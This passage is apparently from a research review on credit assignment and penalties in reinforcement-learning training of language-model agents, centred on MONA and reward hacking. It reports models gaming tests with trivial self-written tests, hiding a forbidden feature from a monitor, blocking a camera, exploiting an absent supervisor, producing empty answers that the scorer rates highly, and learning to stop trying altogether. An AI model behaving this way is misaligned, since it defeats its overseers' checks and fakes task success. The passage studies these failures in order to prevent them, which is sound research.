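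On a set of hard problems, the model trained with VeriGate exploited the scorer less than the model trained on the product of scores. The product-trained model averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from an independent one, while the VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so VeriGate's higher independent score had not yet led to more correct answers.

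### Scoring a run by its worst step

A sum lets many easy, well-scored steps make up for a serious mistake. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, remove this possibility with PURE, a method in which the lowest score determines the return. If step $m$ has the lowest score in a run of $n$ steps, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le m\\ 0 & \text{if } t > m\end{cases}$$

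The worst step and everything that led to it get the lowest score, and later steps get nothing. However long the run, a return can never be larger than a single score, so the agent gains nothing by adding well-scored steps. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight before adding up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\, r_i$$

With the published setting of τ = 0.1, the wrong edit in run A gets 98% of the weight. The first four steps then have returns of about −0.6, and the last two about 0.

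Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. The scorer gave higher scores to the opening steps, which analyse the problem, than to the attempts to solve it, so the model learned to produce analysis without solving anything. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the worst-step rule, the model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training only on correct answers, and needed about 30% as many training steps.

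The worst-step rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the model began giving empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you". The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so these responses scored highly even though nothing followed them. With a different baseline, the model put its whole solution into one very long step. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Much of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the lead over training on correct answers alone shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6, although two other base models also did better with the combined rewards.

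The rule suits mathematical derivations, in which one wrong line usually makes the answer wrong, but agents can often repair their mistakes. Runs A, C and D all contain the wrong edit and have a lowest score of −0.6, although run A used the failed test to fix the bug. Without an outcome reward, PURE would treat run A the same as runs C and D, which submitted broken code.

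## When should later outcomes be kept out of an action's reward?

The methods described so far are meant to assign credit for the final result to the steps that produced it. This works well when the reward measures real success. But if the agent can earn the reward without doing the task, the same methods also reinforce the earlier steps that set up the cheating.

Suppose the project in the bug example has no tests, so the agent writes its own before it edits the code. A reviewer scores the tests, and the agent then gets a reward of 1 if its edit passes them. Half of its edits fail when the tests are thorough, but any edit passes when they are weak.

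| First action | Reviewer's score | Average later reward | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Write weak tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The reviewer prefers the thorough tests, but the weak ones earn a higher return. If the agent writes each kind half of the time, a perfect critic gives weak tests an advantage of +0.15. More accurate credit only makes the agent learn to write weak tests faster. Discounting gives thorough tests the higher return here if γ is below 0.4, but a trainer wouldn't know that threshold for a real task.

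### Finer credit under a flawed reward

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether finer credit assignment prevents this kind of failure. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, for language models. Some of the puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

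In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a tile where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is present. The hidden score includes the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It should complete laps, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single tile. The table gives approximate results for Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO.

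| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |

The untrained models scored poorly on both measures and showed no such gap, so training produced it. (The 14B runs stopped before they had fully converged.)

Switching to GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state, did not help in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation. In Island Navigation, small models learned to walk into the water because ending the episode quickly lost less reward than wandering around. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the main problem is exploration. The model finds a rewarding route early and never tries the safe one, so GiGPO has no safe steps to compare against. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent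 it.

The rewards themselves probably matter as much. With no supervisor present, the shortcut earns more, so the rewards would not encourage an agent that found the safe route to keep using it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the puzzle, completed laps. Its observed reward was 24, barely above the 22 that the trained models got by stepping back and forth, although its hidden score was 48.

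### Replacing later rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose not passing later rewards back at all. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step $t$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

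MONA looks for the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. $r^A$ replaces the sum over later rewards, which drops out as it would with γ = 0.

To apply this, the trainer collects ordinary runs, cuts them into single steps and adds the approval to each step's reward. The usual update then treats each step as a complete run.

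The agent can still learn long plans. It learns to read the right file before editing because the overseer rates that step as useful, even though later success does not reinforce it. The overseer can be a person, a judge, a model trained on human ratings or a hand-written rule, and it can spend far longer judging an action than the agent spent choosing it. But it must not base its approval on what the action led to.

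This rule also avoids penalizing the agent for bad luck. At step 4 of the original bug-fixing run, the overseer might approve of the wrong edit as a quick way to test a guess. The overseer would give the same approval whether the failure message turned out to be detailed or useless.

The paper proves that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the later reward that the expert would expect to collect, and that it finds a best policy if approval equals the later reward under the best possible policy. However, both proofs measure success by the environment's own reward. When that reward has a loophole, the "best" policy may be one that exploits it, so safety depends on an overseer whose forecasts give no credit for exploiting it.

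### What the incentive theorem covers

The safety argument depends on a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher on its training objective by controlling that thing directly. The theorem identifies these incentives by the paths in a cause-and-effect diagram that run from the action, through that thing, to a reward the objective counts.

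In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later situations and all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the situation they depend on. For example, an agent that writes tests gets no extra reward if the tests later prove easy to pass.

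Farquhar and colleagues distinguish *single-step* reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from *multi-step* reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Writing weak tests and then submitting a wrong edit is multi-step hacking. MONA removes the incentive for that, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, for example by writing weak tests that the reviewer overrates.

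The theorem also doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. An agent might write weak tests out of carelessness and exploit them at the next step, or cheat because of goals it picked up elsewhere in training. The paper acknowledges both possibilities but argues that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than having training search for one.

### Three experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same feedback, including scores for early steps, but only ordinary reinforcement learning counted later rewards toward earlier actions.

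#### Writing tests, then code

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model checked that each test was valid and correct but did not check how much the tests covered. The main reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed. The team trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

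After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on tests that the agents never saw.

MONA worked because easy tests earned the agent no extra reward at the step where it wrote them. It did not need an overseer who could spot the easy tests, since the checker could still give full marks to ten copies of a correct test.

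Some features of the setup made the cheating easier to produce. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because the original model was already too good at these problems to improve much. A penalty for long code also favored very short answers. In earlier versions of the task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced safe behavior.

#### Loan decisions

In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The team constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

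$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agent exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, the agent's performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and the same change made little difference to its performance. The team ran each training method five times.

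Training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, but that may not fully explain why this agent hid its use of nationality. The team later found that in one experiment it had accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it, probably because the model already avoided the subject before this training began. Removing the monitor's penalty from the reward would therefore not have been enough to make the agent open about its reasons.

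#### Blocking a camera

The third environment is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box there. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a 10-step run with one box earns 0.90, while a 20-step run with both earns 1.80.

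The team calculated approval from a policy that does the task as intended. They then varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. A horizon of 1 gives MONA, and a horizon as long as the run gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made agents with short horizons fail more often, so they needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe too. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack will be can't use these results to choose a horizon.

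In another test, the agent started out blocking the camera every time, and MONA trained it to stop. This shows that MONA can remove a hack the agent has already found, not just prevent the agent from finding one.

A further experiment with auctions was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude and MONA to prevent it, but the bidders did not learn to collude reliably under either method. The paper's two language model environments have only two steps per run, so they provide little evidence about agents that take fifty steps.

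### Why approval must not come from outcomes

One apparently safe way to produce approval is a form of replay in which a separate frozen model finishes the run after the agent acts. The result of that run becomes the approval for the action, so the action's reward doesn't depend on what the agent itself does later.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, with a frozen model making the decision from the agent's summary. The hacking returned because the agent, though no longer preparing for a later decision of its own, had an incentive to influence the frozen model's decision. It learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

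This problem affects many step scores. VinePPO's continuations, AgentPRM's promise and RUDDER's predictions all estimate the final reward, and measuring progress under another model closely resembles the scheme that failed here. In the example with self-written tests, weak tests raise the chance of the final reward from 0.5 to 1, so an accurate replay would rank them above thorough tests. A step score that agrees with replay would therefore also reward the agent for preparing the hack.

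The paper sets out a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer took over | The agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may be wrong or misled |
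| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may foresee that a hack will pay and approve of it |
| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the real task | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

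The main experiments used the second method, which the team expects to be the right choice in many cases. The third method shows that a more accurate forecast isn't always safer, because a market that predicts rewards perfectly would also predict the rewards from cheating.

### Costs and objections

MONA does not prevent hacking within a single step. In the coding task, for instance, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. The paper advises making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. That could be hard when an agent writes a whole program in one response. An overseer may struggle even with small steps, because the judges in earlier experiments rarely found an agent's first mistake.

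The agent also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players thought it was a blunder, and its value became clear only after the game. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA.

Because of these costs, the team did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor is unreliable.

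That assumption looks weaker now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. It finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but the evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed. This strengthens the case for methods that don't depend on detecting hacks, though MONA addresses only multi-step hacks that training rewards.

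Some developers still pass the final reward back to every step. *T1* (2026) does this with γ = λ = 1 and no added step scores to train an agent for long tasks in a command-line terminal. To limit reward hacking, the developers filter out tasks that the agent could exploit and adjust the reward design. This approach lets the agent learn from real results, but it requires the developers to find loopholes before the agent exploits them.

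The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about MONA's downsides. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which first discussed the idea under its older name, he agrees that MONA solves a narrow problem, because training no longer reinforces small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking. But he expects it to make advanced systems far less capable, possibly unable to do anything significant.

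His main reason is that the overseer lacks the agent's knowledge of the project. Suppose an agent designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To reward this properly, the overseer must distinguish it from thousands of similar-looking but unhelpful questions, which might mean redoing much of the design work. Information gathering is especially hard to score because its value depends on what the agent doesn't know, and an agent trained for approval may claim to be uncertain when it isn't.

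In the bug example, an overseer could easily approve of running the tests. The wrong edit is harder to judge, because its value as an experiment depends on which explanations the agent has already ruled out. Letting the agent explain its choice would help, but the paper warns that this also makes it easier to mislead the overseer.

Byrnes also argues that an agent could still develop long-term goals. To predict what the overseer will approve, the agent has to think about the future, and training might reinforce a preference for certain futures in the process. He bases his analysis on a different kind of AI, one that learns more like a human brain, and cautions that it may not apply to language models.

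Another objection, from online discussion of the paper, is that companies would adopt short-sighted training on their own if long-term optimization caused visible problems. If the problems stayed invisible, companies would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of short-sighted training. The team replied that comparison with an agent trained with MONA could reveal problems nobody had noticed. For example, a coding agent might learn to skip error checks to make its programs faster. Developers could blame the resulting bugs on bad luck until a MONA-trained agent produced fewer of them. The team also thinks that designing good approval takes practice, so a first attempt made only after trouble appears would probably go badly.

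### Learning the approval

In the camera experiment, approval came from a known policy for doing the task correctly. Real tasks rarely have one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on sample runs. One predicts the probability that the agent is behaving as intended, and the other the probability that it is hacking. The difference between them becomes the reward:

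$$r = P(\text{intended}) - P(\text{hacking})$$

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the team's published result without repeating the training. The last row is a new experiment, but it used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the study's configurations ran only once.

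The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also rarely did the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect too little training. Longer training could make the agent more capable or bring the hacking back. Training the second classifier also requires someone to already know what the hack looks like, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

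## How do penalties change what an agent tries?

An agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing, so a penalty can teach it to stop trying. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the task takes 20 steps. If the chance of success is $p$, trying gives an average reward of $p - 0.20$, while stopping immediately gives 0. Stopping therefore gives a higher average reward whenever $p$ is below 0.2.

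More generally, if success earns $R$, failure costs $f$ and each of $T$ steps costs $c$, trying beats stopping only when

$$p > \frac{f + cT}{R + f}$$

A penalty of 0.5 for failure would raise the threshold in this example from 0.2 to 0.47. The threshold falls as the agent proceeds, because the penalties for completed steps no longer affect whether it should continue. Without the failure penalty, the threshold is 0.1 after ten steps.

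But $p$ is only the model's current chance of success. A model that solves a hard task 10% of the time averages a reward of −0.10 when it tries. If one of its runs stops at once, GRPO scores that run above average and reinforces stopping, even though practice might have raised the success rate to 50%. When every run fails, the shortest failure scores highest. The small models in Island Navigation had learned to fail quickly in this way by walking into the water.

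An incentive to stop has no effect unless the model sometimes stops. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on a number puzzle with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, declining is the better choice when the chance of success is below 50%. The 14B model learned to decline 25% of the time, but the 8B model declined only 0.5% of the time. Raising the reward for declining to 0.5, which moves the threshold to 75%, hardly changed this. The 8B model began to decline regularly, on 37% of puzzles, only after the team rewrote its failed attempts as refusals and trained on those too. Its accuracy was then 61%, about the same as before training.

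Some penalties are harder than others to avoid in a sensible attempt. The table shows the six-step bug fix with a penalty of 0.1 per offense.

| Penalty for | What the six-step run pays | An easy way to pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.6, for six steps | Submit at once |
| Errors | 0.1, for the wrong edit | Make only safe edits, or none |
| Repetition | 0 | Try something new, or stop |
| Forbidden actions, such as deleting the tests | 0 | Take a permitted action, or stop |

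### Learning from failed attempts

Penalizing a wrong answer makes other answers more likely, which can preserve variety. Ordinary training on maths problems combines rewards and penalties, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested each separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. One model learned only from its correct answers, each rewarded with +1, and another only from its wrong answers, each penalized with −1.

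The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts, on MATH and on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
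| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from mistakes worked almost as well as GRPO on the first attempt and kept more alternative solutions within reach. Learning only from successes made the model repeat a few solutions and lose others. (On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gaps in the last column are small.)

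The explanation lies in how an update moves probability. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model samples token $y$ and receives a penalty, the logits change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y = -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\pi_v\pi_y \ \text{ for every other token } v$$

where $\pi$ is a token's probability. A reward reverses both signs. Treat each action in the bug example as a single token, and suppose the wrong edit has a probability of 0.5, the correct edit 0.3 and submitting at once 0.2. A penalty for the wrong edit changes their logits by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. The alternatives gain in proportion to how likely they already were.

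Penalising one action makes the alternatives more likely. This is harmless in a maths problem, where the alternatives are mostly other answers. An agent's alternatives may include stopping, so a penalty can make it more likely to submit broken code as well as to make the correct edit. Zhu and colleagues tested only single responses to maths problems with Qwen models. Performance declined after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but not when training kept some weight on correct answers.

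When a run has several steps, penalizing it for failing also penalizes its good early actions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained a search agent with GRPO and compared the first searches of failed and successful runs. By training step 140, about 60% of the failed runs began with a search that found the same documents as a successful run.

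Deng and colleagues found that the model's probability of producing its correct responses began to fall while its reward was still rising. After step 120 this probability fell sharply and training collapsed. Part of the collapse came from the tool output, which differs from the text the model would write and makes its later responses less certain. Adding a term that limits these drops stabilized training and raised a 7B model's average score by 37% relative to ordinary GRPO.

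### Penalizing time and tool calls

A penalty for every tool call works like a penalty for time, so it weighs most on tasks that need many calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents for tasks with several tool calls, therefore penalizes only the calls beyond a budget based on the number in a reference solution. Without this allowance, the penalty would be too harsh on complex tasks that need extra calls to gather information.

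Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, reduce the penalty on hard tasks. They multiply the reward of each run by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of runs in the group that failed, $c$ is the number of tool calls in the run and $c_{\min}$ is the fewest in any successful run. Suppose a successful run makes two more calls than necessary and β is 1, as in the main experiments. If a quarter of the group failed, the run keeps 35% of its reward. If seven eighths failed, it keeps 89%.

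Because the penalty multiplies the reward, a wrong answer scores 0 however many calls the agent made. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving up on a hard question, whereas it would if each step reduced the reward regardless of the result.

The method also forbids tools in at least two of the 16 runs in each group, to show whether the model can manage without them. On nine sets of maths and search questions, a 7B model trained with the method averaged 58.2, compared with 54.2 for GRPO, and made 18% fewer tool calls. Removing the penalty raised the number of calls on one set of search questions from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2, which means many of the extra calls were wasted. Too large a penalty also lowered accuracy.

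Another option is to penalise only unnecessary calls. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a judge decides whether a competent model could answer the question without the tool, and each unnecessary call incurs a penalty of 0.5. A web search during a maths problem counts as unnecessary even if the query is sensible. Because the judge considers what a competent model needs, a weaker model may be penalised for calls that it does need.

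### Penalizing errors

Some errors seem safe to penalise because they almost always accompany failure. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trains a model to solve maths problems by writing and running Python code. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Correct answers came with working code more often than wrong answers did, so the team also tried subtracting 0.5 from any response whose code failed to run.

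Penalizing code that failed to run did not improve a 1.5B model's results. Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty led the model to write overly simple code, which rarely crashes but may not solve the problem. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because, when every answer in a group is wrong, scores differ only by whether the code ran. The model then scores best by writing trivial code or none.

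The penalty was also largely redundant. With only the reward for correct answers, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and more of the code ran without errors. The model saw the error messages, which gave it a chance to learn from crashes without a penalty.

ToRL's penalty applied to the whole response. *CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code, instead gives a penalty of −0.5 to each step whose code fails. This reportedly helped keep the model's output varied during training. The penalty still reaches earlier steps because the method uses discounted returns. If the wrong edit in the bug example got a penalty of −0.5 and the discount factor were 0.9, the useful test run two steps earlier would get −0.41. The correct edit that followed the wrong one would get no penalty.

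### Penalizing forbidden actions

Some actions are unacceptable even when they help an agent succeed. An agent that phones customers might settle more disputes by calling outside business hours or skipping an identity check, and a reward based only on the outcome gives it no reason to avoid either. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) propose rewarding the outcome and penalizing such actions separately. They argue that programs can often detect a bad action reliably but can seldom confirm that an agent is making progress.

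GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so an added signal has to vary between runs. If a run's reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ the added signal, then

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When every run fails or every run succeeds, Var(O) and the covariance are both 0, so all learning depends on Var(Φ). Suppose all four attempts at the bug fail and two of them delete files they should have kept. Scoring those two −1 and the others 0 gives Φ a variance of 0.25, so the model can learn to leave the files alone. If all four delete the files, they all get the same penalty, so the variance is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

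The last term can cancel the others. Suppose two of four runs succeed, and only those two break a rule. With β = 1, each earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the two clean failures. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, so the group provides no signal.

Li and Shi avoid this by scoring individual actions separately from the outcome. A program checks each action against a list of rules, and the penalty applies only to the tokens of the offending action. Required actions, such as checking a customer's identity, earn a bonus. The method normalizes the step scores and the outcome reward separately, then adds them. In a successful run, a forbidden action loses some or all of its credit for the success, while the rest of the run keeps its credit.

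#### The inaction trap

The variance formula shows whether a training signal exists, but not whether learning from it improves the agent. To test this, Li and Shi trained a 30B model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In one version, the only reward was a penalty for steps that produced errors. Success fell to about zero with all three random seeds because the surest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing, which Li and Shi call the "inaction trap".

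Adding a credit for progress to the penalty made results erratic, with two runs collapsing and one reaching perfect success. All three versions without a penalty survived. Li and Shi draw four rules from these and other experiments:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
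3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative. An agent that loses reward for submitting untested code should earn some for running the tests.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes takes the permitted action, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and that it cannot fake compliance.

A judge's mistakes can break the fourth rule. In one customer service test, a model checked its own behavior and found every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Using these checks as a reward barely reduced violations. The agent committed 0.94 per run, compared with 0.38 when a program applied the same rules.

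Even a rule that a program can check may discourage useful work if it doesn't fit the task. On airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, general rules such as confirming before acting led the agent to avoid risky calls altogether. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures prevented this, but the agent did no better than with the outcome reward alone. Working out which change the customer wanted remained difficult, and no general rule could check that.

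#### Fewer violations without less activity

On small tasks in administration and customer service, agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every run. With the full method, almost no runs broke the rules, and success stayed high. Li and Shi then trained a 4B model on TerminalBench, where the agent runs real commands and is penalized for destructive ones. The table gives averages over five seeds.

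| Measure | Outcome only | Outcome and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between seeds. The agent also became more active, so it did not avoid violations by doing nothing. However, both success rates are very low, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties would make a capable agent succeed less often.

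Credits and penalties can make an agent more active without making it more successful. On real software bugs that an 8B model could not solve, they raised its productive actions from about 1.5 per run to 6.5 with one seed and 11.4 with another. The model still solved essentially none of the bugs. Some of the increase was inevitable because those actions earned credit, but penalized habits such as repeating a failed command also became less common.

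#### Rewarding progress as well

The same separate channel can reward progress that a program can verify. In Lean, a proof has a list of remaining goals, and Li and Shi gave a credit each time the list got shorter. The credit goes to single steps, so it does not cancel out as potential-based shaping does in GRPO's totals. The table shows the average number of training rounds needed to reach 90% success, excluding runs that broke down. Muon and AdamW are two methods of updating a model's weights.

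| Model and update method | Reward | Rounds to 90% | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Muon | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4B, Muon | With progress credit | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B, Muon | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B, Muon | With progress credit | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B, AdamW | Outcome only | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

Progress credit made training about 1.6 times as fast with the same update method, and it made training more reliable. It did not raise the final success rate, which reached 100% with Muon in every run that survived. An early trial suggested a speedup of 2.4 times, but the result reversed when Li and Shi repeated the trial with identical settings, so they report five runs of each main version.

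An agent can earn partial credit only if it makes partial progress that can be measured. For software bugs, the natural measure is the share of failing tests that now pass, but two thirds of the 48 bugs examined had only one such test. On the remaining third, a 30B model made no failing test pass in any of 156 runs, so the measure never varied. In another task, the agent had to request access before writing to a protected file, and it never did. Every method based only on rewards failed, but after a single demonstration was added, the agent succeeded every time.

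Li and Shi also acknowledge that they wrote the penalties by hand and worked with test environments instead of the live phone calls the method is meant for. They found the inaction experiment so noisy that they trust only its pattern of which versions survived.

### Penalizing repetition

Penalizing repetition can make an agent explore more. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalize a step only if the environment's response exactly matches one from earlier in the run. The penalty for each repeat is a fortieth of the reward for success, and new responses earn no bonus.

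ALFWorld gives the same reply, "Nothing happens," to every impossible action. The agent can try one such action without losing reward because the reply is new, but it loses reward for any later one, even if the action is different.

The team's 1.5B model, trained with PPO, succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with published results of 90.6% and 67.1% for ProxMO. Their controlled comparison is a better test because its two agents differed only in whether they received the penalty. Each agent trained for 100 steps in ALFWorld and then played the same 128 games in familiar rooms and another 128 in new ones.

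| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps with a repeated reply | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Runs that found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Valid action right after an invalid one | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |

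The penalized agent explored more widely before it succeeded more often. By training step 50, it had seen about 66,000 different situations and the other agent about 50,000, but both had training success rates of about 21%. By step 100, the penalized agent's success rate was 49% and the other agent's was 42%. Dupty and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the change in behavior is what we would expect from the penalty.

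A penalty of a tenth of the success reward destabilized training, and a hundredth made no difference. With a penalty of a fortieth for each repeated reply, the agent repeated about 30 replies per run early in training. Those penalties added up to three quarters of the success reward, and only 11% of runs succeeded. The agent would have scored better by stopping at once, but ALFWorld has no action for stopping, and a failed run continues until the 50-step limit. The agent could reduce the penalty only by finding something new to try or finishing the task.

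In WebShop, an agent can end a run early by buying any product, and the penalized agent still did well there. But the controlled comparison covered only ALFWorld, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of penalizing repetition when an agent can easily give up.

Exact matching also suits ALFWorld because its replies come from fixed templates. At a command line, a changing timestamp would make every reply look new, and an agent could avoid the penalty by printing random text.

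Too small a penalty for useless steps also causes problems. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a 4B agent learned to put off answering by taking steps that revealed nothing, such as turning on the spot in a grid world. Rules against such steps raised the share of useful steps from 21.2% to 28.0% in one set of games, and the agent gathered enough evidence to answer about as often as before. But the rules relied on an exact calculation of what each step could reveal, which is rarely possible outside simple games.

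### Which penalties discourage trying?

A penalty discourages an agent from trying when even a sensible attempt is likely to incur it. Time penalties are the clearest example, since every attempt takes steps, and they discourage attempts most on long tasks with a low chance of success. Applying the time penalty only to successful runs avoids this problem, because a long failed attempt then receives no less reward than giving up.

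Penalties for errors discourage experiments whose results the agent cannot know in advance. A penalty for failed edits would punish step 4 of the bug fix, even though the failure message from that step revealed the bug. There is little direct evidence that such penalties suppress exploration, since ToRL found only that one such penalty did not help. Starting the penalty later might preserve some of these experiments.

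Penalties for repetition and forbidden actions mostly discourage waste or harm, because a good run can usually avoid them. They become a problem when the task requires what they penalize. An agent that reruns the tests after three different edits may get the same error message each time, and a penalty for receiving repeated replies would then discourage it from checking its work.

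## When should failures start to be penalised?

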